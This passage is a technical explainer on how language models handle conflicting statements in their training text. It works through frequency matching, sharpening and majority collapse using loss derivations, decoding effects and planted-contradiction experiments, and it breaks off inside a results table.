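# Whether Language Models Represent Disagreement in Their Training Text as Uncertainty or Settle on the Majority Answer

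## What disagreement in training text is, and where a model could show it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening "The capital of France is", it produces a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next, and these probabilities add up to one. They come from training, in which developers have the program predict each token in a very large collection of documents, the corpus, from the tokens before it. The developers repeatedly adjust the program's internal settings, the weights, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. This first stage produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant that answers questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage as learning the distribution of language in the corpus, and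 adds that any such corpus contains errors and half-truths.

Next-token prediction does not label any document as true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the same probabilities can be used to predict text or to generate it, and that the two tasks are judged by different standards. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that generates a whole sentence about a named woman eating a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday has almost certainly invented the event.

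The two jobs also diverge where people have written incompatible things about the same fact, which is common. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google return conflicting evidence. A model trained on such text might spread its probability over the versions, state lower confidence, carry some internal trace of the conflict, or give the most common version as if there were no other.

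Suppose many documents in a corpus state the height of a certain mountain, and 70% of them give it as A while 30% give it as B. This is corpus disagreement, in which different documents assert incompatible answers to the same question. The corpus share of A is the fraction of statements about the height that assert A, here 0.7. A is the majority version and B is the minority version. When the trained model is given the words "The height of the mountain is", its output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before one is selected. Different ways of writing the same height, including different punctuation, count as one answer.

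### Why documents give different answers

Documents can differ because somebody made an error, because the fact changed, because people dispute it, or because the question has several correct answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, worked with much the same categories when they had expert annotators sort 458 search queries by how the retrieved pages disagreed. Their examples show how different the cases are:

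- **Error.** One page dates the start of the fifth season of *Prison Break* to May 30, 2017. It began on April 4; May 30 was the day it ended, so somebody probably took the finale for the premiere.
- **Change over time.** Pages put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they were written.
- **Dispute.** Some sources recommend intermittent fasting to people with diabetes and others warn them off it.
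- **Several correct answers.** In a police context "CI" can mean Confidential Informant or Circle Inspector.

The annotators separated the last kind from the rest by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. For "CI" one person could, so the answers don't conflict and the question just isn't specific enough. Errors, changes and disputes put rival claims into the corpus, but adding dates reconciles claims that differ only because something changed. For example, 37 countries at one time and 38 at a later one are both true.

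The test is hard to apply because answers that seem to contradict each other may concern different things. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages show that these dates refer to different divisions of the company, first car releases and so on. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a large set of constructed contradictions, counts such ambiguity as a cause of conflict alongside misinformation and change over time. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington, the name of both the first American president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. A tally of answers without their surrounding documents cannot distinguish such cases from mistakes.

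It is also hard to say how common each kind is. Cattan and colleagues found 115 queries with compatible answers, 115 with conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 with outdated information and only 5 with misinformation; in the remaining 161 the sources agreed. But they chose queries that were likely to produce conflict, and they suspect that search engines had already kept the worst pages out of the results. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, a 2026 paper that reuses the same queries and categories, had to add false claims to get enough misinformation to study. No search engine filters a training corpus, so 5 in 458 is a poor guide to how much plain error it contains.

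The disagreement over the mountain's height could be of more than one of these kinds. A might include an ice cap that B leaves out, or B might be the height from before an earthquake. Below, we assume the mountain has one true height that doesn't change, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

### Where the disagreement could show

Researchers call incompatible answers inside a single model an intra-memory conflict, as opposed to a conflict between what the weights encode and what the user's prompt contains, but their definitions differ. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model giving different responses to similar inputs. It lists contradictory training text as one cause, along with randomness in word selection and later edits to the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) defines it by what the weights encode about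 a subject. A model that has stored both heights and answers A every time has a conflict under the second definition but not the first. The second is more useful here because it leaves open whether a stored conflict ever shows in the model's answers.

A model could show disagreement in its training text in four places. The most direct is its output probabilities, where the developer makes them available. Researchers can also sample answers by asking the same question many times and counting the responses; *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) asked each question 100 times. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers that have the same meaning and measures, as a single number, how widely the answers spread across the groups.

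A third place is the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it computes an answer. Pham and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, GPT-2 XL, on biographies that contradicted each other about a person's university or employer, and another copy on consistent biographies. They read off a provisional answer at each layer and found that the two copies grew more certain together until layer 40, after which the copy trained on contradictions became less certain. The last place is verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states in words or numbers, as in "I am 90% sure".

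For the probabilities themselves, three terms cover most of what can happen:

| Pattern | Meaning | Possible values for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | Each version gets a probability equal to its corpus share | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Sharpening | The majority version gets more than its corpus share | 0.85 and 0.15 |
| Majority collapse | Nearly all the probability goes to the majority version | 0.99 and 0.01 |

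Frequency matching is a convenient baseline because it predicts an exact number. In the main corpora of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each mathematics problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched frequencies would therefore prefer the correct solution exactly half the time, and any reliable deviation from half needs another explanation.

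A model can match the frequencies of answers in its training text at one place and collapse to a single answer at another. Suppose its output probabilities are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and the program that runs it always picks the most probable answer. It will then answer A every time. Asked how sure it is, the same model may output 95% or 60%, because that figure is also generated text and nothing in next-token training ties it to the 0.70. The final probabilities can also be almost all on A while earlier layers still carry information about B. A result about sampled answers is therefore only indirect evidence about what the network has stored.

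Missing information flattens the output distribution just as competing information does, according to *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of facts that change or that people dispute. A model trained on very little text about the mountain will scatter its probability over many plausible heights, and a measure of overall spread may not distinguish it from a model trained on many examples of each of two heights. Looking at which answers receive the probability helps. If nearly all of it is on A and B, simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

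### What the probabilities should match

Whether 0.70 and 0.30 are the correct probabilities, and anything sharper is overconfident, depends on what the probabilities are supposed to describe.

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. In the standard example, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Dawid, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* measures a language model's calibration against the truth, so answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Kalai and Vempala instead measure it against the text. They define a model as calibrated when the pieces of information it generates with a given probability make up, on average, about that fraction of naturally occurring language. They also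 assume, to keep the mathematics simple, that the corpus contains no false statements, so they don't address what a model should do with a false minority version. In the mountain example, a model calibrated to corpus share must give B 30% of the time, whether or not B is false.

A simple calculation shows how far the two targets can diverge. Suppose seven documents support A and three support B, each document is independently right with probability 0.7, and one of the two heights is correct, with both equally likely before anyone reads the documents. The probability of this pattern is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ if A is true and 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ if B is true. The ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁴, so the odds in favor of A are about 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. A reader who gave A a probability of only 70% on this evidence would be badly underconfident.

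The formula behind this goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who worked it out for juries. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the probability that the majority is right as

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

where p is the reliability of each juror and m is the margin, the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. The proportion does not appear in it. Seven documents against three and 52 against 48 both have a margin of four, and both give 0.97 if each document is right with probability 0.7. Seventy against thirty has the same corpus share as seven against three, but a margin of forty, and the odds climb to roughly 500 trillion to one. Corpus share is simply the wrong quantity to read as confidence about the height.

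Those odds are absurd for any real mountain because of the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that each document is right with probability 0.7, which equals the corpus share only because the example was built that way. If that probability were 0.55, seven documents against three would make A about 69% likely, and the naive reading would be nearly correct. The starting odds also matter, as List's more general version of the formula shows. With reliability at 0.7, someone who had good reason beforehand to give A only a one-in-ten chance would end up at about 77%.

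Independence is the assumption that fails most often on the web. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists it, along with the competence of individual voters, as a premise of Condorcet's theorem. People who write about a mountain usually look up its height rather than measure it. Suppose only four of the seven documents for A are original sources and the other three copied them without checking, while the three for B are independent. The effective margin is then one, and the probability that A is right falls to exactly 0.70. If all seven copied a single page, A has one independent source against B's three, and the probability that B is right is about 0.84. Corpus builders remove duplicate text, as Kalai and Vempala mention, but this doesn't catch a height copied into a newly written travel guide.

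Sharpening is therefore an error about the corpus, but not necessarily about the world. A probability of 0.97 for A overstates how often people write A, but it may still be well calibrated about the mountain. Calibration can only be checked over many facts. If the majority is right in 97 of every 100 cases that split 70 to 30, then 0.97 is the calibrated probability. If it is right in 70, then matching the frequency in the text would have been correct about both the corpus and the world. Even good calibration would not show that the model had weighed independent sources, since a general tendency to favour common answers could produce the same result.

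The jury calculation also applies only to disagreement caused by errors. Documents naming an official who held a post for ten years may outnumber those naming a successor two months into the job by a hundred to one, and all the older documents may have been correct when written. A dispute over values may have no single true answer to calibrate to, and when a question has several correct answers, a spread of answers can be correct.

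### Uncertainty about the text and about the mountain

Statisticians call the two sides of this divide aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, gives the traditional definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from data that are fundamentally unclear and can't be reduced, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model not knowing something and can be reduced. Contradictory training text usually counts as aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies it this way, and Marjanović and colleagues liken intra-memory conflict to aleatoric uncertainty.

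When the task is predicting text, this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge can't remove it. Someone who knew the corpus perfectly and read a random document about the mountain up to just before the height would still face 70/30 odds on the next words. That is about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The mountain has only one height, though, and uncertainty about it is epistemic because a surveyor could remove it. Both labels can be right because they only have meaning relative to a task. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that changing the setting of a learning problem can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other.

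More documents would reduce epistemic uncertainty if they were independent, as the jury formula shows. But if every document descends from one of two old surveys, another million copies add no information about which survey was right, while one new measurement settles it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that such cases exist. In Young's construction, the training data are coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit, so no number of flips reveals the bit, but a single observation from another source does. Young calls this uncertainty mechanism-reducible, meaning that only a change in where the data come from will remove it.

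Uncertainty about the next words can also shrink in another way. The 2019 paper shows that two overlapping groups of data points can become separable once the learner sees one more feature of each point. In a corpus, that feature might be the kind of document. If every geological report gives A and every travel page gives B, a model that can tell the two kinds apart from the preceding sentences is no longer uncertain about which height comes next, but it has learned nothing more about which height is right.

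## What next-word training and decoding do to a 70/30 split

During training, a model's score on each token depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average score over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

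For the mountain, suppose each height is a single token and every document leads up to it with the same words, so the model has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. If it gives A probability p and B the rest, its average loss on the height is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p). It is negative below p = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above, so the loss is lowest when the output probabilities equal the corpus shares.

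| Probabilities for A and B | Average loss (nats) | Excess over matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

The training objective alone therefore heavily penalizes collapse onto the majority answer. A model that gives A 99% has twice the average loss of one that gives each height 50%, because each document stating B adds 4.6 nats. Mild sharpening, from 70/30 to 85/15, adds only 0.07 nats to the average loss on one token of a document, so the objective does little to prevent it.

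The individual updates show the same balance. If p is the probability the model gives A, a document stating A raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − p, and a document stating B lowers it in proportion to p. At p = 0.99, seven documents stating A raise the score by a total of 0.07, while three stating B lower it by 2.97. At p = 0.7, both totals are 2.1, so they cancel.

The result holds for any number of versions. It follows from an identity used in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026): cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true shares plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those shares. The model can't change the entropy, and the divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the probabilities match the shares exactly.

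Real models don't reach the exact minimum of the loss, but Kalai and colleagues give an argument that requires only a local minimum. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings that a model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale all the model's probabilities to add up to one. If the model's total probability on those strings differs from their frequency in the corpus, some factor would lower the loss. A model at a local minimum has no such improvement left, provided it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This guarantees less than frequency matching because it pools many facts. For example, a model that gives 70/30 for each of two mountains whose corpus shares are 90/10 and 50/50 is calibrated on average but matches neither. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that large language models approach the corpus shares, even with unlimited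 data.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the model keeps training on new documents. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen (2023), reports that developers avoid repeating text when they can. But good text is limited, and a model that trains on the same documents repeatedly can memorize which answer each one gives. It can then give A nearly 100% in the documents that state A and B nearly 100% in the others, and its training loss on the height drops below 0.61 towards zero. The training loss is then a poor guide to what the model will do with a new question.

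Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on held-out text fell for roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the turning point sooner. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found a similar late rise on high-entropy tokens, which are hard to predict, and the tokens of a disputed height may well be among them. But neither paper studied disputed facts, and a higher loss could come from sharpening towards A, drifting towards B or favouring some third figure.

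Many facts appear in too few documents for the split between answers to mean much. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every document is correct. A model trained on three documents that split two to one may likewise put much of its probability on answers that none of them gives.

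Limited capacity has a similar effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up a fifth of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero accuracy until the biographies' share reached 30%, then jumped to 80% at a share of 40%. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. In their account, a model with limited capacity does best by storing whatever lowers its loss most per unit of capacity, which excludes the biographies when their share is below a threshold.

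The same reasoning applies to one disputed fact. If 1,000 heights are plausible, a model that stores nothing and spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 6.9 nats. Storing A alone lowers the loss to 2.7, and storing B as well lowers it to 0.6. Storing A reduces the loss about twice as much as adding B, so a model without the capacity for both would do best to drop B. Its best probability for A is still 0.7, with the other 0.3 spread over the remaining heights, nearly all of which nobody wrote. Small models do put probability on answers that never occurred in training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* evaluated models trained on mathematics with no planted errors. Of the probability the smallest model gave to the candidate solutions tested, about a third went to solutions that had never occurred, compared with 0.3% for a model of 86 million parameters.

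*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves a different limit on capacity. If a network's last layer has too few dimensions, the network can't produce the true distribution in at least one context. The theorem doesn't identify the context, so it gives no particular reason to expect errors on a two-way split.

Uneven wording matters because the loss applies to strings, and A and B are meanings that can each be written as several strings. Suppose documents write A in three ways, with shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and all write B in the same way, with a share of 0.30. B is then the most common string, although A is the more common answer. A model that matched every string's share would still give A 0.70 and B 0.30 when the variants were added up, but real models only approximate these shares, and their errors could add up too.

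Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that next-word training mostly produces calibrated probabilities for whole answers, however they are phrased. If a model puts 70% on its most likely answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the loss. Training should correct such simple errors, as long as the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to end up at each answer. They tested this by drawing 50 responses per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics problems, calibration broke down when the models wrote out their reasoning first, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't predict the result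 of a long calculation in advance. The tests measured calibration against correct answers, averaged over many questions, so they support the proposed mechanism but don't show whether the probability of any single answer matches its share of the corpus.

The order of the documents doesn't change where the minimum is, but it does affect the path training takes, and training may not reach the minimum. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities into the training of OLMo, an open model, and tracked the probability of the new facts at each step. The probability jumped after every exposure, then decayed following a power law as training moved on to other text. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than paraphrasing it, but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at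 a similar level. A height that appears mostly in the last documents should therefore get a higher probability than its share of the corpus.

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, isolated the effect of training order by keeping the corpus shares identical. They generated records of 25,000 invented people between 2000 and 2024, and some details, such as a person's employer, changed over the years. Models that saw each person's records in date order did well on the most recent period and badly on the others. Models that saw the same records shuffled did reasonably well on all periods.

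The order in which a model sees its training text can leave a trace in its internal activations. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model on text about six sets of people, one set after another. A probe (a small classifier) trained on the activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't test whether the trace affects which of two conflicting answers a model gives.

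Finally, the derivation treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns from other facts can shift the split. A model that has learned to multiply can predict the right answer to a new problem, but not a person's random error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, correct solutions received 59% of the probability against random errors at 86 million parameters, compared with the 50% that frequency matching predicts. They had no such advantage over errors that followed one consistent rule. Other facts help less in predicting a mountain's height, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call an arbitrary fact, one that follows no pattern, such as a birthday.

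### When the kind of document predicts the version

The least realistic assumption is that every document has the same words before the height. Suppose the 30% of documents that give B are old gazetteers and the 70% that give A are modern web pages. The preceding text then determines which height comes next. A model that recognizes the two styles perfectly has no loss on the height, while a model that always assigns 70% to A and 30% to B still has an average loss of 0.61.

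For dates, Zhao and Zhu show that knowing the year lowers the best achievable loss by the conditional mutual information between the year and the answer, which is how much the year reduces uncertainty about the answer once it is clear which fact is in question. With the gazetteers, the document's style fully determines the answer, so the loss falls by the full 0.61 nats.

Suppose a user types "How high is the mountain?" in ordinary modern English. The best prediction weights each style's answer by the probability of that style given the prompt, so if the modern style has a probability of 97%, the answers split 97/3. Judged on this question alone, the model seems to have undergone majority collapse, yet it predicts both sets of documents perfectly and would give B after a paragraph of Victorian prose. The effect can also favour the minority answer. If B were common on question-and-answer forums,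 a prompt phrased like a forum post could make B the more probable answer despite its 30% share.

Experimenters who ask only a bare question therefore can't tell conditioning from collapse. They need to vary the text before the question or put both versions in documents of the same kind.

The order of the training data again partly determines whether a model learns the distinction. In Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered records, nearby entries for the same person usually agreed, so knowing the year barely helped the model predict the value. Shuffling the records put conflicting values close together, which made the year useful for telling them apart.

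### From probabilities to one answer

A user normally sees an answer rather than the output distribution. Decoding is the step that produces the answer from the distribution. Greedy decoding, one of the common methods Chang and Bergen list, takes the most probable token every time, so the answer is always A, whether the model gives A 70% or 99%.

Temperature sampling draws a token at random after adjusting the probabilities. It raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one:

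P(A) = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the 70/30 split unchanged. At 0.5 it becomes about 84/16, since 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84, and at 0.25 it becomes about 97/3. These figures assume that A and B differ in a single token. For longer answers, temperature applies at every token, so the result depends on how the probability is divided at each one.

Nucleus sampling, another common method, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a 70/30 split between two heights, a total of 0.7 keeps only the majority height, A, while a total of 0.9 keeps both.

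Developers choose these settings for reasons unrelated to disputed facts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how errors build up as a model generates a long text. The standard remedy is to cut off the less probable tokens, which improves the quality of the text but reduces its diversity. This can also remove the minority version of a disputed fact.

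### Winning with 40%

The most common version can have well under half of the statements, which makes it a plurality rather than a majority. Suppose 40% of documents give a mountain's true height and the other 60% are split among twelve different errors, with 5% each. A model that matches these frequencies is wrong more often than right when it samples at temperature 1. With greedy decoding it is always right, because the true height is eight times as common as any single error. A temperature of 0.5 raises the true height's share from 40% to about 84%, the same figure as for A in the 70/30 split, so a user who sees the right height in 84% of answers can't tell whether its underlying share was 70% or 40%.

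Decoding can therefore make a model more accurate than the text it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model that perfectly minimizes the loss reproduces the average of its sources, and that at temperature 1 this average can't outperform the best source. Low-temperature sampling can, because it works like a vote among the sources. They trained three models on chess games, each limited to players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1,500, but the third didn't surpass the best players in its training data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diversity in its games.

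Like the jury calculation, this vote requires independent errors, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes. If the 60% of documents that were wrong had all copied the same height, greedy decoding would return that height every time.

A correct greedy answer is also poor evidence that training favoured the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact* compares 12-million-parameter models trained on two kinds of error. Greedy decoding solved 47% of test problems when the training errors were random, and so could take many forms, but 32% when they followed a single consistent rule. Even the models trained on random errors assigned correct solutions only about 32% of the probability on the training problems, less than the 50% that frequency matching predicts. When errors are split among many forms, the correct answer can rank first without becoming more probable.

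### How many answers it takes to tell

Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the distortions of decoding, but estimating the split takes more than a few answers. A model that matches 70/30 gives A ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The probability is 0.35 for a model that has sharpened to 90/10 and 0.90 for one that has collapsed to 99/1. Ten straight As are good evidence that the model doesn't match the 70/30 split, but they don't distinguish moderate sharpening from collapse.

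Two Bs in ten answers are hardly any evidence either way, since that result has a probability of 0.23 under 70/30 and 0.19 under 90/10. Most users get only one answer, and an A is likely under all three. With 100 samples, the two models are easy to tell apart, because the matched model should give about 30 Bs, typically varying by 5, and the sharpened one about 10, typically varying by 3.

Telling whether a model matches the split in its training documents or sharpens it requires the corpus as well as the exact output distribution. Tomov and colleagues prove that any output distribution matches one set of true shares perfectly and is far from another, so no calculation on the output alone can distinguish the two cases. For example, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 are frequency matching if the documents split 70/30, but sharpening if they split 55/45.

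## Training experiments with planted contradictions: how much probability each version receives

Researchers who write the contradictions themselves can set the exact share of training texts that gives each version. They then train a model on those texts and compare the probability it assigns to each version with that version's share.

An experiment needs an unequal split to detect sharpening, in which a model gives the majority version more probability than its share of the training text. When two versions appear equally often, neither is the majority, and raising both probabilities to the same power and rescaling them leaves 50/50 unchanged. Equal splits can still reveal a preference that frequency doesn't explain, such as one for correct answers. Pham and colleagues measured probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL after planting two contradictory answers equally often. Those results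 fit frequency matching, but they would also fit a model that turns 70/30 into 90/10.

### Measuring a preference for correct answers

Konstantin Krestnikov's experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* mostly use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation) and gave each one a right and a wrong worked solution. The models were trained from scratch on these texts, so they had no other source of mathematics.

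The corpora differ in the kind of error their wrong solutions contain. In one, each wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. An average of 12 different arbitrary slips were possible per problem, though the corpus contains only one of them for each. The consistent rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.

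Krestnikov's main measure is the aggregate share:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% however large N is, because the correct solution occurs once, one wrong solution occurs once, and the others never occur. The measure excludes any probability the model assigns to text other than the correct solution and these wrong ones, so it isn't the model's overall chance of answering correctly.

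Earlier work on contradictory data generally used pair accuracy instead, which measures how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. If a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 errors will appear, it gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. Pair accuracy is then 100%, even though the wrong solutions together get the same probability as the correct one.

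In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov mistakenly took a rise in pair accuracy as evidence that models filter out errors they can't predict. The models had 3.5 million parameters and were trained on one to ten wrong rules, with a rule picked at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the same models' aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90% while the aggregate share fell to 39%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now uses the experiment to show how much pair accuracy can rise without any change in preference.

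### Results when both versions are equally common

The main results, averaged over four training runs at each size, are:

| Parameters | Aggregate share against random errors | Pair accuracy against random errors | Aggregate share against one consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

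Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for correct solutions at every model size, but the aggregate share exceeds 50% only at 86 million parameters, where it is 59%.

Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that nobody wrote, and each of these counts against the correct one, so their low figures don't mean that they prefer errors. Krestnikov therefore reports no preference below 86 million parameters, but warns that this effect could hide a small preference.

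The size at which the preference appears also depends on the corpus. Krestnikov built a second corpus in which the right and wrong solutions belong to different problems. On this corpus, the aggregate share was 50.2% at 3.5 million parameters, 57.6% at 12 million and 59.4% at 86 million. The largest model's results were similar on both corpora, but on the second the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

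Slight sharpening of the probabilities could produce a result nine points above matching without any preference for truth. When the wrong half of the probability is scattered over a dozen forms, the correct solution is by far the most probable single string, so sharpening favors it. If the wrong half were spread evenly over 12 forms, a temperature of 0.87 would raise the correct solution from 50% to 59%. If a single wrong rule held that half, the same temperature would leave the split at 50/50. The results at equal shares fit this explanation about as well as they fit a preference for correct answers.

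When the wrong solutions followed a consistent rule, the models came close to frequency matching. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions are on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length, the shares are between 46.7% and 49.3%. A mistake that every text makes in the same way therefore received about as much probability as its frequency warranted, with no reduction for being wrong.

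One consistent rule, which adds a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and leaves the rest correct, did lose probability. Correct solutions received 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though there was only one wrong form and the lengths matched. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so we can't say that models always match frequencies when the error is consistent.

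Krestnikov also tested ordinary facts, using training text that was half Wikipedia paragraphs and half paragraphs with names swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Across the four model sizes, the models rated the true version of a new paragraph more likely than the false one in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which shows no preference for the truth. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph has only one false version, though it does not give the actual probabilities. The result is unsurprising, since the false paragraphs were as consistent as the true ones and the models had no other evidence about which were true.

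### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours whatever takes the least information to store. Correct mathematics follows from a few rules, while each random slip has to be remembered separately. If this explained the preference for correct solutions, a wrong rule that requires storing more numbers should receive less probability. Krestnikov tested wrong rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% against them, respectively, so the preference did not grow with the amount to store.

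A later experiment kept the possible wrong answers the same, at about 17.5 per problem, but varied how wrong answers were chosen for the corpus. In the random version, nothing in the problem indicated which wrong answer would appear. In the predictable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong answer through a fixed table of ten offsets. Intermediate versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, used the architecture of the open model Qwen3, and were tested on problems they hadn't seen in training.

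| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Aggregate share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From the sum of two or three last digits (two smallest sizes only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one last digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One consistent rule, with a single wrong form | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

Frequency matching again predicts 50%, or slightly more after a small correction. Making the error predictable from one digit reduced correct answers by 11 to 13 points at every size.

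Correct answers still received 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, so these models do not seem to have come to prefer the false system. At 474 million parameters, the figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and 32% to other wrong answers that the corpus would never have given for that problem. A model that had fully learned the digit rule would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selected wrong one. These models had learned the rule only in part, which left a lot of probability on the other wrong answers.

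Krestnikov can't determine whether the predictable errors gained probability or just made the models less sure of the correct answer, because Krestnikov saved only ratios and deleted the models' weights. The random-error and predictable-error corpora also contain different problems. And a 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 architecture chose correct answers over random errors only 51.2% of the time, so the preference for correct answers may depend on the architecture.

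Increasing the number of parameters sevenfold changed the share against random errors by at most about two points, in no consistent direction. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models increasingly settle on correct answers, but 3 billion parameters is still small, and these models processed less than half of their training texts.

### When correct answers are outnumbered

Krestnikov also trained models of 86 million parameters with two or four random errors for each correct solution. If the models matched the frequencies in their training data, the correct solution would receive a share of 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of errors per problem.

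| Errors per correct solution | Predicted by matching | Measured, all problems | Measured, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

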